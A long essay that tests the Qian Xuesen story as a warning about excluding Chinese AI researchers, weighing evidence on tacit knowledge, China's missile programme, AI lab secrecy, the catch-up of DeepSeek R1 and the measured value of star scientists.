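# How far the Qian Xuesen analogy holds for competition over AI researchers

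## Qian Xuesen's departure and the argument built on it

Qian Xuesen (1911–2009) was a Chinese aerospace engineer who helped start American missile research and later led China's missile programme. American documents usually spell his name Tsien Hsue-shen. He lived in the United States for twenty years, came under suspicion as a Communist in 1950, could not leave for the next five years, and sailed for China in September 1955. Writers on technology policy now cite him as a warning that driving out gifted foreign scientists sends them to rival countries, and some apply the warning to Chinese AI researchers. The usual version of the story, in which America deported a genius and China got a missile programme, omits much that bears on whether the warning is sound.

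### Training and war work

Qian studied railway engineering at Jiaotong University in Shanghai. He saw Japanese aircraft bomb the city, and switched to aviation when he won a scholarship to study in America. He reached MIT in 1935. The historian Shellen Wu writes in *Tensions of the Endless Frontier* that he struggled there with experimental work and the long hours in wind tunnels. After his master's degree he moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to work under Theodore von Kármán, the Hungarian-born aerodynamicist, and earned his doctorate there in 1939. His strength was theory, and he did the mathematics for a small group of Caltech students who fired home-made rocket motors around the campus.

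During the war, that hobby became a weapons programme. Zuoyue Wang (2000), in a review of *Thread of the Silkworm*, Iris Chang's biography of Qian, writes that Qian helped Kármán set up the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, ran its propulsion section, and had a large part in the first American missiles. In 1945, with top-secret clearance, he helped the Air Force plan its postwar research and went with Kármán to investigate German rocketry. He was a Chinese citizen throughout. Publishing his wartime research after 1945 made him a leader in aeronautics, in Wang's judgement perhaps second only to Kármán. He became a permanent resident in 1947 and took up the Goddard chair at Caltech in 1949.

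### Suspicion, arrest and detention

On 6 June 1950 FBI agents questioned Qian about the Communist Party, and the Army revoked his clearance. The FBI claimed that he attended Party meetings in the 1930s and that his name appeared on a Party list. Qian denied membership. At a hearing that November he conceded that he might have attended social gatherings that were really Communist meetings. But according to Wu, the immigration service produced no conclusive evidence that he belonged to the Party.

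The officials had reasons to be nervous. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, years before most Americans expected it. Early in 1950 the British announced that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. Communists had just won the civil war in China. A government in that position could sensibly review who had access to missile research, and Qian had friends in the circles that worried it. None of this is evidence that he was disloyal, and five years of investigation turned up no document showing that he had been a member of the Communist Party.

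In a passage that Seton Hall University posted for a history course, Chang writes that Qian took the loss of his clearance as an unforgivable insult and decided on impulse to go back to China. He booked passage for his family. Customs officers then found thousands of pounds of papers in his luggage and told the press they had seized secret code books. The supposed code books were tables of logarithms, and investigators found nothing classified in the shipment. By then immigration officers had arrested him and locked him up for two weeks, on the charge that he had hidden Communist Party membership when he re-entered the country in 1947.

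The immigration service wanted to deport Qian, but the military and the State Department wanted to keep him because they thought he was too valuable to send to Communist China. In April 1951 the immigration service ruled that he was a Communist and therefore deportable. The government then postponed the deportation and forbade him to leave Los Angeles County. FBI agents bugged his telephone, opened his mail and followed his family.

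American policy towards the roughly 5,000 Chinese students and scientists then in the country showed the same confusion. A later essay, *Transnational Science during the Cold War* (Wang, 2010), traces how that policy changed. In October 1949 State Department officials still hoped that as many as possible would go home, even under a Communist government, and carry American influence with them. Hundreds went, including Deng Jiaxian, who took a doctorate in nuclear physics at Purdue in 1950, returned the same year without being forced out, and became a major architect of the Chinese bomb. The first clear sign of a reversal came in September 1951, when a ship carrying twenty-one Chinese students home stopped at Honolulu and immigration officials would not let nine of them back on board. Others who applied to leave soon got letters threatening a $5,000 fine or up to five years in prison if they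 tried.

Counts of the people held back range from 120 to about 175. By the spring of 1954, the State Department doubted that holding them was useful. Drumright wrote in a *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* that very few if any of the 120 still detained had the scientific stature to endanger American security by working in China. He also complained that the Justice and Defense departments would not review the cases unless diplomats promised to release these people only in exchange for Americans in Chinese jails. The detentions had begun as a way to contain knowledge, but were becoming a way to bargain for prisoners.

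### The release

Many retellings describe Qian's release as a prisoner swap, which fits the dates only loosely. Yafeng Xia's *Negotiating the Return of Civilians* (2021) shows from Chinese Foreign Ministry files that China freed eleven American airmen on 31 July 1955, the day before American and Chinese ambassadors opened talks in Geneva, and that its negotiator announced the release at the first session to set a friendly tone. The United States revoked its order against Qian on 3 August. According to the State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva*, his had been the only such order in force since 24 March. The two sides did not reach their agreement on civilians until 10 September.

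Still, each government knew what the other wanted. Wu reports that Secretary of State Dulles had proposed to Eisenhower exchanging the remaining students for American prisoners, and Qian was the only person the Chinese ambassador named. On 7 August, four days after the order lapsed, the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) was still telling its negotiators to cite a letter from Qian to a senior figure in Beijing as proof that Chinese students could not easily get home. It seems fair to call this a bargain, but "one man for eleven" oversimplifies it.

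"Deported" is also imprecise. Qian received a deportation order in 1951, but in 1955 he told the immigration service that he intended to sail from Los Angeles on 17 September, and he left that day with his family on an ordinary liner.

By then he had not seen classified work for more than five years. *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder*, a 2026 blog essay by Daniel, quotes Eisenhower's reason for agreeing to the release: later research had overtaken whatever secrets Qian knew in 1950, and the Soviet bloc had them anyway. (Daniel dates the president's approval to 4 August, a day after the State Department's date for the revocation.) This reasoning was convenient for a president who wanted prisoners back, but it was plausible because rocketry was advancing quickly. Some later accounts have exaggerated what Qian took with him. Allen Thomson, a former CIA analyst, told the Federation of American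 Scientists about a Defense Intelligence Agency briefing in which Qian was said to have worked on devices to get the Titan missile's warheads past enemy defences. But the Air Force did not award the Titan contract until October 1955, the month Qian reached China. Thomson had the impression that nobody had checked the facts.

The officials who revoked Qian's clearance have a partial defense. If he had kept it and still gone home in 1955, he would have taken five more years of secrets with him, including the early work on intercontinental missiles. But the years in Los Angeles did not reduce his general ability. He turned to the theory of automatic control, which requires no clearance and is very important for guiding missiles, and published a textbook on it, *Engineering Cybernetics*, in 1954.

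### Whether he would have stayed

The warning holds only if Qian was content to stay in America until the government turned on him. A fair amount of evidence suggests he was. He had tenure at Caltech and permanent residence, which was hard to get when the law admitted only 105 Chinese immigrants a year. Wang and Wu write that he had decided to seek American citizenship, and Wang dates the application to 1949, the year of the Communist victory.

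His wife, the singer Jiang Ying, later contradicted this and told a Chinese-language television channel that he had never applied. But she said so decades afterwards, in a country whose official story left little room for his having sought American citizenship. Wu notes that an exhibit in Shanghai presents his return as a voluntary act of love for the homeland. The better evidence against a settled wish to stay comes from 1950. Qian announced that he would resign from Caltech within about two weeks of losing his clearance, which suggests he had already thought about leaving. That August he told Dan Kimball, the under secretary of the Navy, that he meant to go to China to deal with family matters and then come back. He may have meant it, but with a war on in Korea, he might not have been able to return.

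Qian would probably have stayed through the early 1950s if the government had left him alone, but little can be said about the decades after that. What happened to others suggests he might have stayed longer. The United States held back about 150 Chinese for their technical skills, and only 39 had left by the time the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, an American group concerned with student exchanges, counted them after the detention orders ended. However, few of them had spent two weeks in a cell and five years under surveillance, as Qian had.

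### The warning in use

*Why China is winning the weapons war* (Dunning 2024) begins with a diagram that Qian drew on a Caltech blackboard in 1949, of a craft that climbs to the edge of space and glides back around the globe, and connects it to the hypersonic weapon that China reportedly tested in 2021. Daniel goes further and traces a line from Qian to the Chinese-made aircraft and missiles that Pakistan used against India in May 2025. Seventy years and the work of many thousands of engineers separate Qian from those weapons. The resemblance between his diagram and the hypersonic weapon is weak evidence that he was responsible for it, particularly since he drew the diagram in public, in California.

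Wu's 2024 essay is more careful and discusses AI directly. Wu discusses Qian alongside two other Chinese scientists who trained in the United States, and warns that American efforts to stay ahead could backfire by creating a hostile environment for top researchers at a time when China produces nearly half of the world's leading AI talent. Wu adds that suspicion based on country of origin would have missed Fuchs, who was a British national. China in Space's *America Produces More Qian Xuesens* responds to the US government's announcement in May 2025 that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students in "critical fields". The article lists AI among those fields and reports that Chinese universities were already making unconditional offers to the affected students.

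These writers have different mistakes in mind. Qian's own lawyer, Grant Cooper, called it a tragedy that the government had let such a man go to China to have his brains picked. His complaint is about the decision in 1955, and it implies that the government should hold on to people like Qian, by force if necessary. Daniel argues that the real error was revoking Qian's clearance in June 1950, and that everything later followed from it. This implies nearly the opposite remedy, which is to treat such people well so that they will not want to leave. Anyone who cites Qian in favour of openness has to be relying on Daniel's complaint, but much of the anger people feel at the story comes from Cooper's.

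### Three claims

Underneath the warning are three separate claims, and it needs all of them.

One claim is that Qian brought China knowledge it could not otherwise have got. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder cannot fully write down and that others learn by working alongside them. Codified knowledge is set down in papers, blueprints, computer code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI model), and others can copy it without the author. Undisclosed knowledge is knowledge that someone could write down, or already has, but keeps secret. Qian had all three. His published papers were in libraries, and the missile data he had seen before June 1950 was secret but ageing. What he had learned about choosing problems and running a rocket laboratory was tacit, and five years without a clearance would have done it far less harm. China was also about to receive missiles and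 advisers from the Soviet Union, so whether it could have got what it needed without Qian is an open question.

The argument claims that Qian made a large difference to the outcome. The measure of this is his counterfactual value, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if others had filled his place. His achievements alone don't establish it, because someone else might have achieved many of the same things a little later. However, Wang thinks China decided to start its missile programme largely because Qian had come back. If so, his value was considerable before he had designed anything.

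The final claim, about exclusion, is that American policy caused the transfer and that China gained by it. Talent exclusion means expelling researchers, refusing them entry or pushing them out because of their nationality or suspected loyalty. The government's treatment of Qian in June 1950 fits that definition. But it then detained him for five years to keep him in the country, and released him for diplomatic reasons. Knowledge also moved without exclusion, as when Deng quietly went home from Purdue.

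Applying Qian's case to the present assumes that the same three things are true of AI researchers. The assumption is easy to miss because the nationalities and the atmosphere of suspicion are similar. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes several well-known Chinese-born AI researchers who have returned to China, and years of uncertainty over student visas, beginning in 2018, that made it harder for others to stay in America. It also cautions that people return for varied and often personal reasons. In its limited data, a growing share of China's best AI researchers never came to America. Qian had twenty years of American training and war work when he left. These researchers have none, so a policy of exclusion, whatever its other effects on them, cannot cause them to take American know-how back to China.

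## What knowledge moves only with people

The chemist Michael Polanyi gave the classic reason for thinking that some knowledge moves only with the people who hold it: "we can know more than we can tell." Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, points out that Polanyi had a political motive. Polanyi feared state planning of research, and if the essential knowledge was personal, no government could take possession of it or manage science without scientists. His motive is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

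### Lasers and bombs

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new type of high-pressure gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run one in 1968, kept it classified for two years, and announced it early in 1970. The equipment was cheap, and someone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. Success was easy to judge, since the laser either worked or did not. Collins began his interviews in the summer of 1971, when a fair amount about the laser had already been published. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried.

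The main trouble was that people with a working laser did not know which of its features mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and could not machine it. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

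Secrecy also made the laser harder to build from published papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always includes enough to show that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from tacit knowledge and how much from undisclosed knowledge. It also gives less support than one might expect to the idea that a rival has to hire people. Of the twelve transfers between laboratories that Collins mapped, only four involved someone moving for a long period. Visits and telephone calls were enough for the rest. Collins also mentions in a footnote that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version of the laser.

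In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the argument to nuclear weapons. The version in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. They define tacit knowledge, as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The "perhaps" allows for knowledge that nobody has yet bothered to write down but that people may record later.

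Two attempts to copy the American plutonium bomb provide evidence that some knowledge moves only with people. Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb, and Soviet physicists decided that a copy was safer than their own design. The copy took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent the original. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and who compiled a manual from memory, but the British took five years. None of the Los Alamos veterans knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode, and when the British explosive castings shrank unevenly, the team filled the gaps with PVC tape.

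These timings are weaker evidence than they seem, because other things also slowed the programmes. The Soviet Union had to build an entire industry to produce plutonium, and even a perfect manual would not have sped up reactor construction much. Britain had less money, and other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge much of this, and also that the first test in every foreign programme seems to have worked, which is some evidence against the view that each country must relearn the skill through practice. Engineers in later programmes already know that a bomb can be built, and they can bring relevant skills from work on civilian reactors or conventional explosives.

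Dennis concludes more modestly that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and costlier but is unlikely to stop it. He adds that tacit knowledge can stop being tacit. When biologists began copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but later laboratories could buy a machine. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson similarly think that better communications are making tacit knowledge in the life sciences explicit and spreading it, as Nature reported in 2014. So it matters how long a skill stays tacit, as well as whether it is tacit now.

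### What Moscow sold

Qian arrived in China in October 1955, but a year later Chinese officials still did not think his knowledge was enough to build missiles soon without foreign help. They had asked Moscow for comprehensive aid in August 1956, and Moscow had offered little beyond teaching and fifty university places. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012) quotes a Chinese report from that October, written a week after Qian became director of the new missile academy, which estimated that on these terms China would need at least seven or eight years before it could engage in missile research and production. The report was partly an argument for more aid, so officials had a reason to be pessimistic.

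The Soviet government became generous in the summer of 1957, after Mao backed Khrushchev in a struggle over the Soviet leadership, and a Chinese delegation went to Moscow in September to negotiate. *Meeting of the Ministry of Defense Industry* (1957), the Wilson Center's stenographic record for 25 September, records Qian going through a draft agreement with a Soviet official named Domrachev and asking for prices. An R-2 ballistic missile would cost 533,000 rubles without its ground equipment. The full technical documentation would provisionally cost about 3 million, which covered the paper and the labour of putting it in order. China also wanted plans for two research institutes, one for rockets and one for guidance. With blueprints for the institutes' special equipment, these would cost 17.5 million rubles, about the price of thirty-three missiles.

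Those figures reflect Soviet labour costs, so they are a poor guide to what each item was worth to China. Domrachev gave a more useful indication when he told Qian that China would not create any rockets unless it created the two institutes.

Qian then asked about fuels, oxidisers, raw materials and radio equipment, and about which factory should make a fuse. He also asked how to divide the fifty students among the different missiles, a question Domrachev left to the Ministry of Higher Education. Many of his questions were about industrial production, and Caltech had not taught him the answers, but his background probably helped him to ask them. If Soviet specialists, like the scientists Collins interviewed, answered questions but volunteered little, a buyer who knew what to ask would have learned more from them.

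The two governments signed an agreement on 15 October. In December two trains brought sixty wagons of R-2 missiles and related equipment to the Chinese border, and Moscow sent 103 specialists to teach the Chinese how to operate them. According to Shen and Xia, the instruction was one-to-one for three months, and then the Chinese ran the courses themselves. By late July 1958, 1,357 soldiers had learned to handle the missile.

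The R-2 was already out of date. FAS's *DF-1* describes it as essentially a modified German V-2, a rocket that Qian had studied in Germany in 1945. He told the soldiers that it was not advanced but would teach them and save them from detours. He must already have known the general principles of such a rocket. The Soviet Union added a working example, the factory documents, and people who had done the work before.

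The Soviet Union also limited what its experts could say in China. When the Soviet missile expert Aleksandr Savel'ev left for China in 1959, his commander told him to lecture only on equipment that China already had. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the Chinese programme, concluded that Moscow wanted China to copy obsolete weapons and stay well behind.

### After the specialists left

The last Soviet advisers left in August 1960. Erickson (2014), in *China's space development history*, writes that Chinese leaders had expected the withdrawal and had ordered technicians at the missile test base to learn everything they could before it happened. On 10 September, China launched a Soviet-made R-2 with Chinese propellant, and on 5 November it launched its own copy of the missile.

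Most of the teaching had already happened, which makes the speed less impressive. According to Our China Story, a history website, the project's code name, 1059, came from a plan to finish the copy by September 1959 and fly it that October. It flew thirteen months late. By the same account, the departing specialists took their teaching plans and technical data with them. The launch is good evidence that documents, samples and almost three years of instruction were enough for China to make an old missile, but it does little to show that China could have done so without them.

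The DF-2 was harder because China was now trying to design a missile itself. The first launch, in March 1962, failed because the missile's body vibrated in flight and the engine structure was too weak to withstand the vibration. Erickson attributes the failure to the engineers having copied a missile without learning how its parts affect one another or how to design one. Qian flew in to direct the investigation. The academy improved its ground testing and quality control, and the DF-2 flew successfully on 29 June 1964 and in every other test that year and the next.

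Losing the Soviet specialists did not stop China, but China took almost four years to get from a copy to a reliable design of its own. Nobody can say how much of that time Soviet designers would have saved, particularly since Moscow let them discuss so little. Qian's leadership of the academy did not prevent a basic design failure either. He was one man, and his experience was in theory and in a much earlier generation of rockets.

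Foreign observers could easily miss China's missile work. In April 1962 American analysts doubted in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* that any substantial missile production was under way in China. By Erickson's count, fourteen Chinese missile factories had employed more than 15,000 people in 1961.

### How open AI research is

American frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest current level of ability, no longer reliably follow the AI field's practice of putting papers online, often with the code. That practice would seem to leave little knowledge that moves only with people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, and gave competition as one of the reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on papers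 it considered strategic. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose, reported in December 2025 that the average score had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year, though its criteria had also changed.

Chinese labs disclose more about their methods than American labs do. DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025 with downloadable weights and a paper on its training. A year later it expanded the paper from 22 pages to 86. But DeepSeek has not released its training data, and Alibaba, which releases the weights of many of its models, withheld those of its largest, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025. Even so, an American lab can learn more from DeepSeek's papers than DeepSeek can from OpenAI's.

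A rival can get papers and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without hiring anyone. A model loses its edge within months as better ones come out, but ideas can stay useful much longer. The transformer, the design behind most language models, dates from a 2017 paper by Google researchers. As with the R-2, the new owners of an open-weight model can use it, take it apart and adapt it, but they learn little from it about the failed designs that came before.

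### Copying what labs keep secret

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case of a rival catching up with a frontier lab's undisclosed training method. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, and published charts showing that results improved with more training and more time to work on each problem. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. R1 scored about 80% on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, level with the full version of o1 released in December.

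DeepSeek's central method was fairly simple. The model writes a batch of attempted solutions to a problem whose answer a computer can check. Each attempt gets a score, mainly for correctness, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the batch average. In an early version, this alone raised the AIME score from 15.6% to over 70%. The paper also describes two approaches that DeepSeek could not get to work. Published papers usually leave out such failures, but a departing colleague could describe them.

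Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, although OpenAI had little to gain from saying so. The four months between o1's release and that of DeepSeek's model don't measure how long the work took. DeepSeek had published the scoring technique in February 2024, before o1 existed, so it may already have been close. Still, by announcing o1, OpenAI showed every competitor that the approach worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the first atomic bomb helped later programmes in the same way.

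Rivals can also use distillation, training one model on another's outputs. A mid-sized model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on the AIME problems, while the same model trained directly with reinforcement learning scored only 47%. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these labs and favours tighter export controls, so it is an interested party. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's outputs, although its web data may have contained some.

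A rival can use distillation to copy much of a model's behaviour without learning how the model was trained. That is enough to catch up, but a lab that wants to get ahead has to know how to train a better model than the one it is copying.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If that is roughly how long these secrets keep their value, they go out of date far faster than missile data did in the 1950s. But this evidence is biased towards secrets that got out. If a frontier lab has a method that nobody else has managed to reproduce, outsiders may not know that it exists.

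### Skill in running the work

The remaining knowledge is a tacit sense of which experiments are worth the computing time and what to do when a training run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong. In 2022, Meta took the unusual step of publishing the logbook from training OPT-175B, a large language model. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and made the model learn in smaller steps. Anyone can read what they did, but it is harder to learn from a logbook when to intervene and when to leave the run alone.

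A lab can acquire this skill without hiring, by training models and making its own mistakes. The main constraint is compute, because learning this way uses chips and computing time. DeepSeek had evidently learned a good deal by December 2024, when it reported that training its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, without once having to go back to an earlier saved copy. That figure excluded the earlier experiments, where much of the learning would have happened.

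This kind of judgement probably lasts longer than any particular training method, though researchers have rarely measured it directly. Some of it will be built into standard tools, as happened with the polymerase chain reaction. In February 2025 DeepSeek released several pieces of the software it uses to run large training jobs, so engineers elsewhere who use them no longer have to solve the same problems themselves.

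### Qian and the departing AI researcher

A senior researcher who leaves an American frontier lab for a Chinese one resembles Qian most in this tacit skill, which travels with the person and can't be found in a customs search. Such a researcher would also know which approaches had failed and could guess what lay behind a rival's vague announcement, much as Qian knew what to ask in Moscow.

When Qian arrived in China, it had no missile institute, no missile factories and hardly anyone who had worked on rockets. An AI researcher who moves there today can join a lab that already trains strong models, whose staff have learned from their own failures and will already know much of what the newcomer knows. A researcher who comes from a large lab may also have seen only part of the work there, as was the case for the British scientists who returned from Los Alamos.

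Qian had seen nothing classified for five years when he sailed, but someone who resigns from a frontier AI lab may know the results of last week's experiments. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to agreements not to join a competitor for up to a year, and paying them in the meantime. A year is long compared with the few months between the releases of o1 and R1, so a researcher's secrets could be out of date by the end of it, but their judgement would lose much less of its value.

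## How much difference one scientist makes

One way to estimate a scientist's value to a rival country is by how much later the country would have achieved a result without them. Nobody can observe when that would have happened, so every such estimate is partly a guess, but simple arithmetic shows which guesses are too high.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a country wants a missile. It needs ten years to build the factories, test stands and fuel plants. Meanwhile its engineers work on the design, which will take them twelve years on their own or eight with the help of a foreign-trained expert. The missile can't fly until both jobs are complete, so:

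time to first flight = hardware time or design time, whichever is longer

Without the expert, the project takes twelve years. With him it takes ten, because the design is finished in eight years but the factories aren't ready for another two. He shortens the design work by four years but the whole project by only two. If the engineers could have finished the design in nine years by themselves, he would have saved the country no time, however good his work was.

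A scientist who persuades the government to start a year earlier brings forward the factories as well as the design, so the project gains the full year. An expert with influence over ministers may therefore be worth more than a better engineer who lacks it.

### Qian's work in China

Erickson repeats four contributions that Iris Chang credits to Qian. He inspired and goaded the people under him. He taught them theoretical formulas, which they adapted to practical problems. He developed a way of managing large systems that limited bureaucracy. He also shaped the organisation and technical direction of China's first generation of missiles. Only teaching the formulas required a rocket theorist, and the other three contributions are mostly what a good director does.

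Qian also had access to Mao and to the premier, Zhou Enlai. Li Jin, who worked under Qian, told Chang that the two leaders listened to him. "He got us the funding," Li said. The dates fit Li's account. Qian sent the leadership a proposal for an aviation and missile industry on 17 February 1956. Zhou chaired a meeting on it in March and decided in May that China would develop missiles, and the missile academy opened in October with Qian as director.

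China might well have started a missile programme without Qian. Mao had approved a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, nine months before Qian arrived, and a bomb needs something to carry it. In January 1956 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, said that China would develop rockets even if the Soviet Union did not help, but Qian was already advising him, so the remark is poor evidence of what Peng would have wanted otherwise. Wang's view that Qian's return largely explains the decision may be right about its timing, but a government set on having nuclear weapons probably would not have gone without missiles for long.

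Erickson also gives Qian a critical role in China's choice of missiles over aircraft. One argument for missiles was that China's H-6 bomber could not reach Moscow or Washington from any Chinese base. Others could have made that argument without Qian's expertise, though perhaps not with his authority. By early 1960 the military leadership had put missiles ahead of even the atomic bomb.

In 1962 Qian argued for adopting PERT, an American scheduling method that charts every task in a project and the tasks that must come before it, so planners can see which delays will hold up the whole project. Erickson thinks PERT gave China an advantage that even the Soviet Union lacked. But the US Navy used PERT for its Polaris missile in the late 1950s, after Qian had left the United States, so he must have learned of it in China. Political turmoil disrupted its use from 1966 to 1978, and it contributed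 most to the missiles and satellites that came afterwards.

Qian's influence could also do harm. In 1958, Dunning recounts, he published an article that used the energy in sunlight to argue that China could increase its farm output at least twentyfold. Some of his peers thought the article encouraged Mao's merger of peasant farms, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

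### The people around him

About a hundred other Western-trained specialists returned to China at around the same time as Qian, according to Erickson. They included Yao Tongbin in materials, Zhuang Fenggan in aerodynamics and Yang Jiachi in automatic control. In 1999 the Chinese government gave medals to twenty-three scientists for their work on the country's early nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. Eighteen of them had studied in western Europe or North America, including ten in the United States. Two of the missile designers among them, Ren Xinmin (University of Michigan) and Tu Shou'e (MIT), had been back in China since the 1940s.

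Without Qian, one of these people or an army officer would probably have run the academy under Marshal Nie Rongzhen. Nie did much of the organising himself. He resisted demands for unrealistically ambitious missiles during the Great Leap Forward, kept five-sixths of the academy's working hours for research rather than politics or manual labour, and in 1961 stepped in to stop officials expelling recruits on political grounds. None of this depended on Qian, though his reputation may have made the programme easier to defend.

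China's atomic bomb program is the nearest thing to a control case for the missile program. The two had the same leaders and similar priority, and both lost Soviet help. Qian knew about the bomb work and took some part in it, but Erickson, following Chang, concludes that he did not play a decisive role. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, less than four months after the DF-2 missile's first successful flight. So China could complete a very difficult weapons project without depending on Qian. The comparison is imperfect because the bomb program had its own returnees, such as Deng Jiaxian, and China may have had more good nuclear physicists than rocket engineers.

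### Would China have waited until the late 1970s?

*The China Cloud*, a book by two Americans published within about a year of China's 1966 nuclear missile test, made a much larger claim. As Dunning quotes it, the book claimed that without the "intentional aid" of the American authorities, China would not have built its nuclear weapons, or the rockets to carry them, until the late 1970s.

The claim about American aid is hard to accept for the bomb. Mao approved the programme while Qian was still in Los Angeles, and Deng Jiaxian had gone home freely in 1950. The claim is more plausible if American aid includes an American education, but it then becomes an objection to admitting Chinese students at all, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson people usually draw from Qian.

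The claim is more plausible for the rockets. The DF-2 flew less than eight years after the academy opened. Qian's absence would have had to delay that flight by another thirteen years to push it to 1977, even though China had Soviet missiles and documents to copy and engineers such as Ren and Tu. But a short delay could have grown, because the Cultural Revolution began in 1966 and at first brought work on a later missile, the DF-4, almost to a standstill. The DF-4's first launch failed in 1969, and rapid progress came only from 1975. If the DF-2 had still been failing its tests in 1966, China might have lost many more years.

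A delay of two to five years seems a fair guess, with some chance of a much longer one. Even that may overstate the effect on China's nuclear deterrent, which needed a warhead as well as a missile. The leadership approved work on a bomb small enough for a missile only in September 1964, after the DF-2 had flown, and China first fired the two together in October 1966. A one-year delay to the DF-2 might therefore have delayed the nuclear missile very little.

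### What economists have measured

A single scientist's life provides no comparison group, so economists have studied events that removed or added many scientists at once, for reasons unrelated to how their research was going. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the Nazi dismissals of scientists with the wartime bombing of university buildings. When a department lost a tenth of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies) and stayed lower, whereas losing a tenth of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. In related work, Waldinger attributes the lasting decline to weaker replacements. *War and Science in Ukraine* also attributes most of that country's wartime fall in research output to the loss of people.

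Losing one person has a smaller effect. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, using 5,267 pairings of a star with a co-author. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted publications fell by 5 to 8% relative to those of similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived, and did not recover. The fall was steeper for co-authors who worked on closely related topics, but no steeper when the star had been well connected to funders, which the paper suggests is because the co-authors were missing the star's ideas. With an average of 47 co-authors per star, the total loss is roughly the output of two to four co-authors, in addition to the star's own work.

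A field as a whole may not suffer when it loses a star scientist. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the deaths of 452 star scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They found that collaborators then published less in the dead scientist's field, while outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star.

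For a country that gains scientists, the closest evidence comes from the chemists who fled Nazi Germany. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) identifies 26 who worked in the United States. It compares 60 patent classes in which the émigrés were active with 106 in which only other German chemists were. American inventors' patents rose by 31% more in the émigrés' classes. A second estimate, based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, is 71%. The paper includes it because émigrés may have ended up in unpromising fields, partly because antisemitic employers kept them out of better ones. The estimates shrink when the paper allows for trends already under way in each class.

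Most of the increase came from Americans new to these fields, and the inventors already there did not become more productive. Similarly, Chang describes Qian training and directing people who had never worked on rockets. But immigrant scientists don't always add to the total. Moser and colleagues cite research finding that after Soviet mathematicians moved to America, American mathematicians in the same fields published less, possibly because they were competing for a fixed number of journal pages and other resources.

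These studies are good evidence that scientists are harder to replace than buildings. They are much weaker evidence of how many years one person can save a state programme, because they count papers and patents, while a missile programme needs one working missile and its best results may stay secret. Moser and colleagues say they could not measure the Manhattan Project's émigré physicists this way because so much of that work was classified. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their 2019 results to "big science", where a few very large teams dominate. An average over 112 professors also leaves out Qian's unusual ability to get a government to move engineers and money.

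### Teams, coincidence and computing power

Modern AI research is often big science in this sense. *苹果、谷歌都没留住月之暗面创始人* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Financial Times column, reports that researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced 356 people behind DeepSeek's main models. There are also more possible replacements than there were in 1955. According to Carnegie China figures in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, 40.6% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier.

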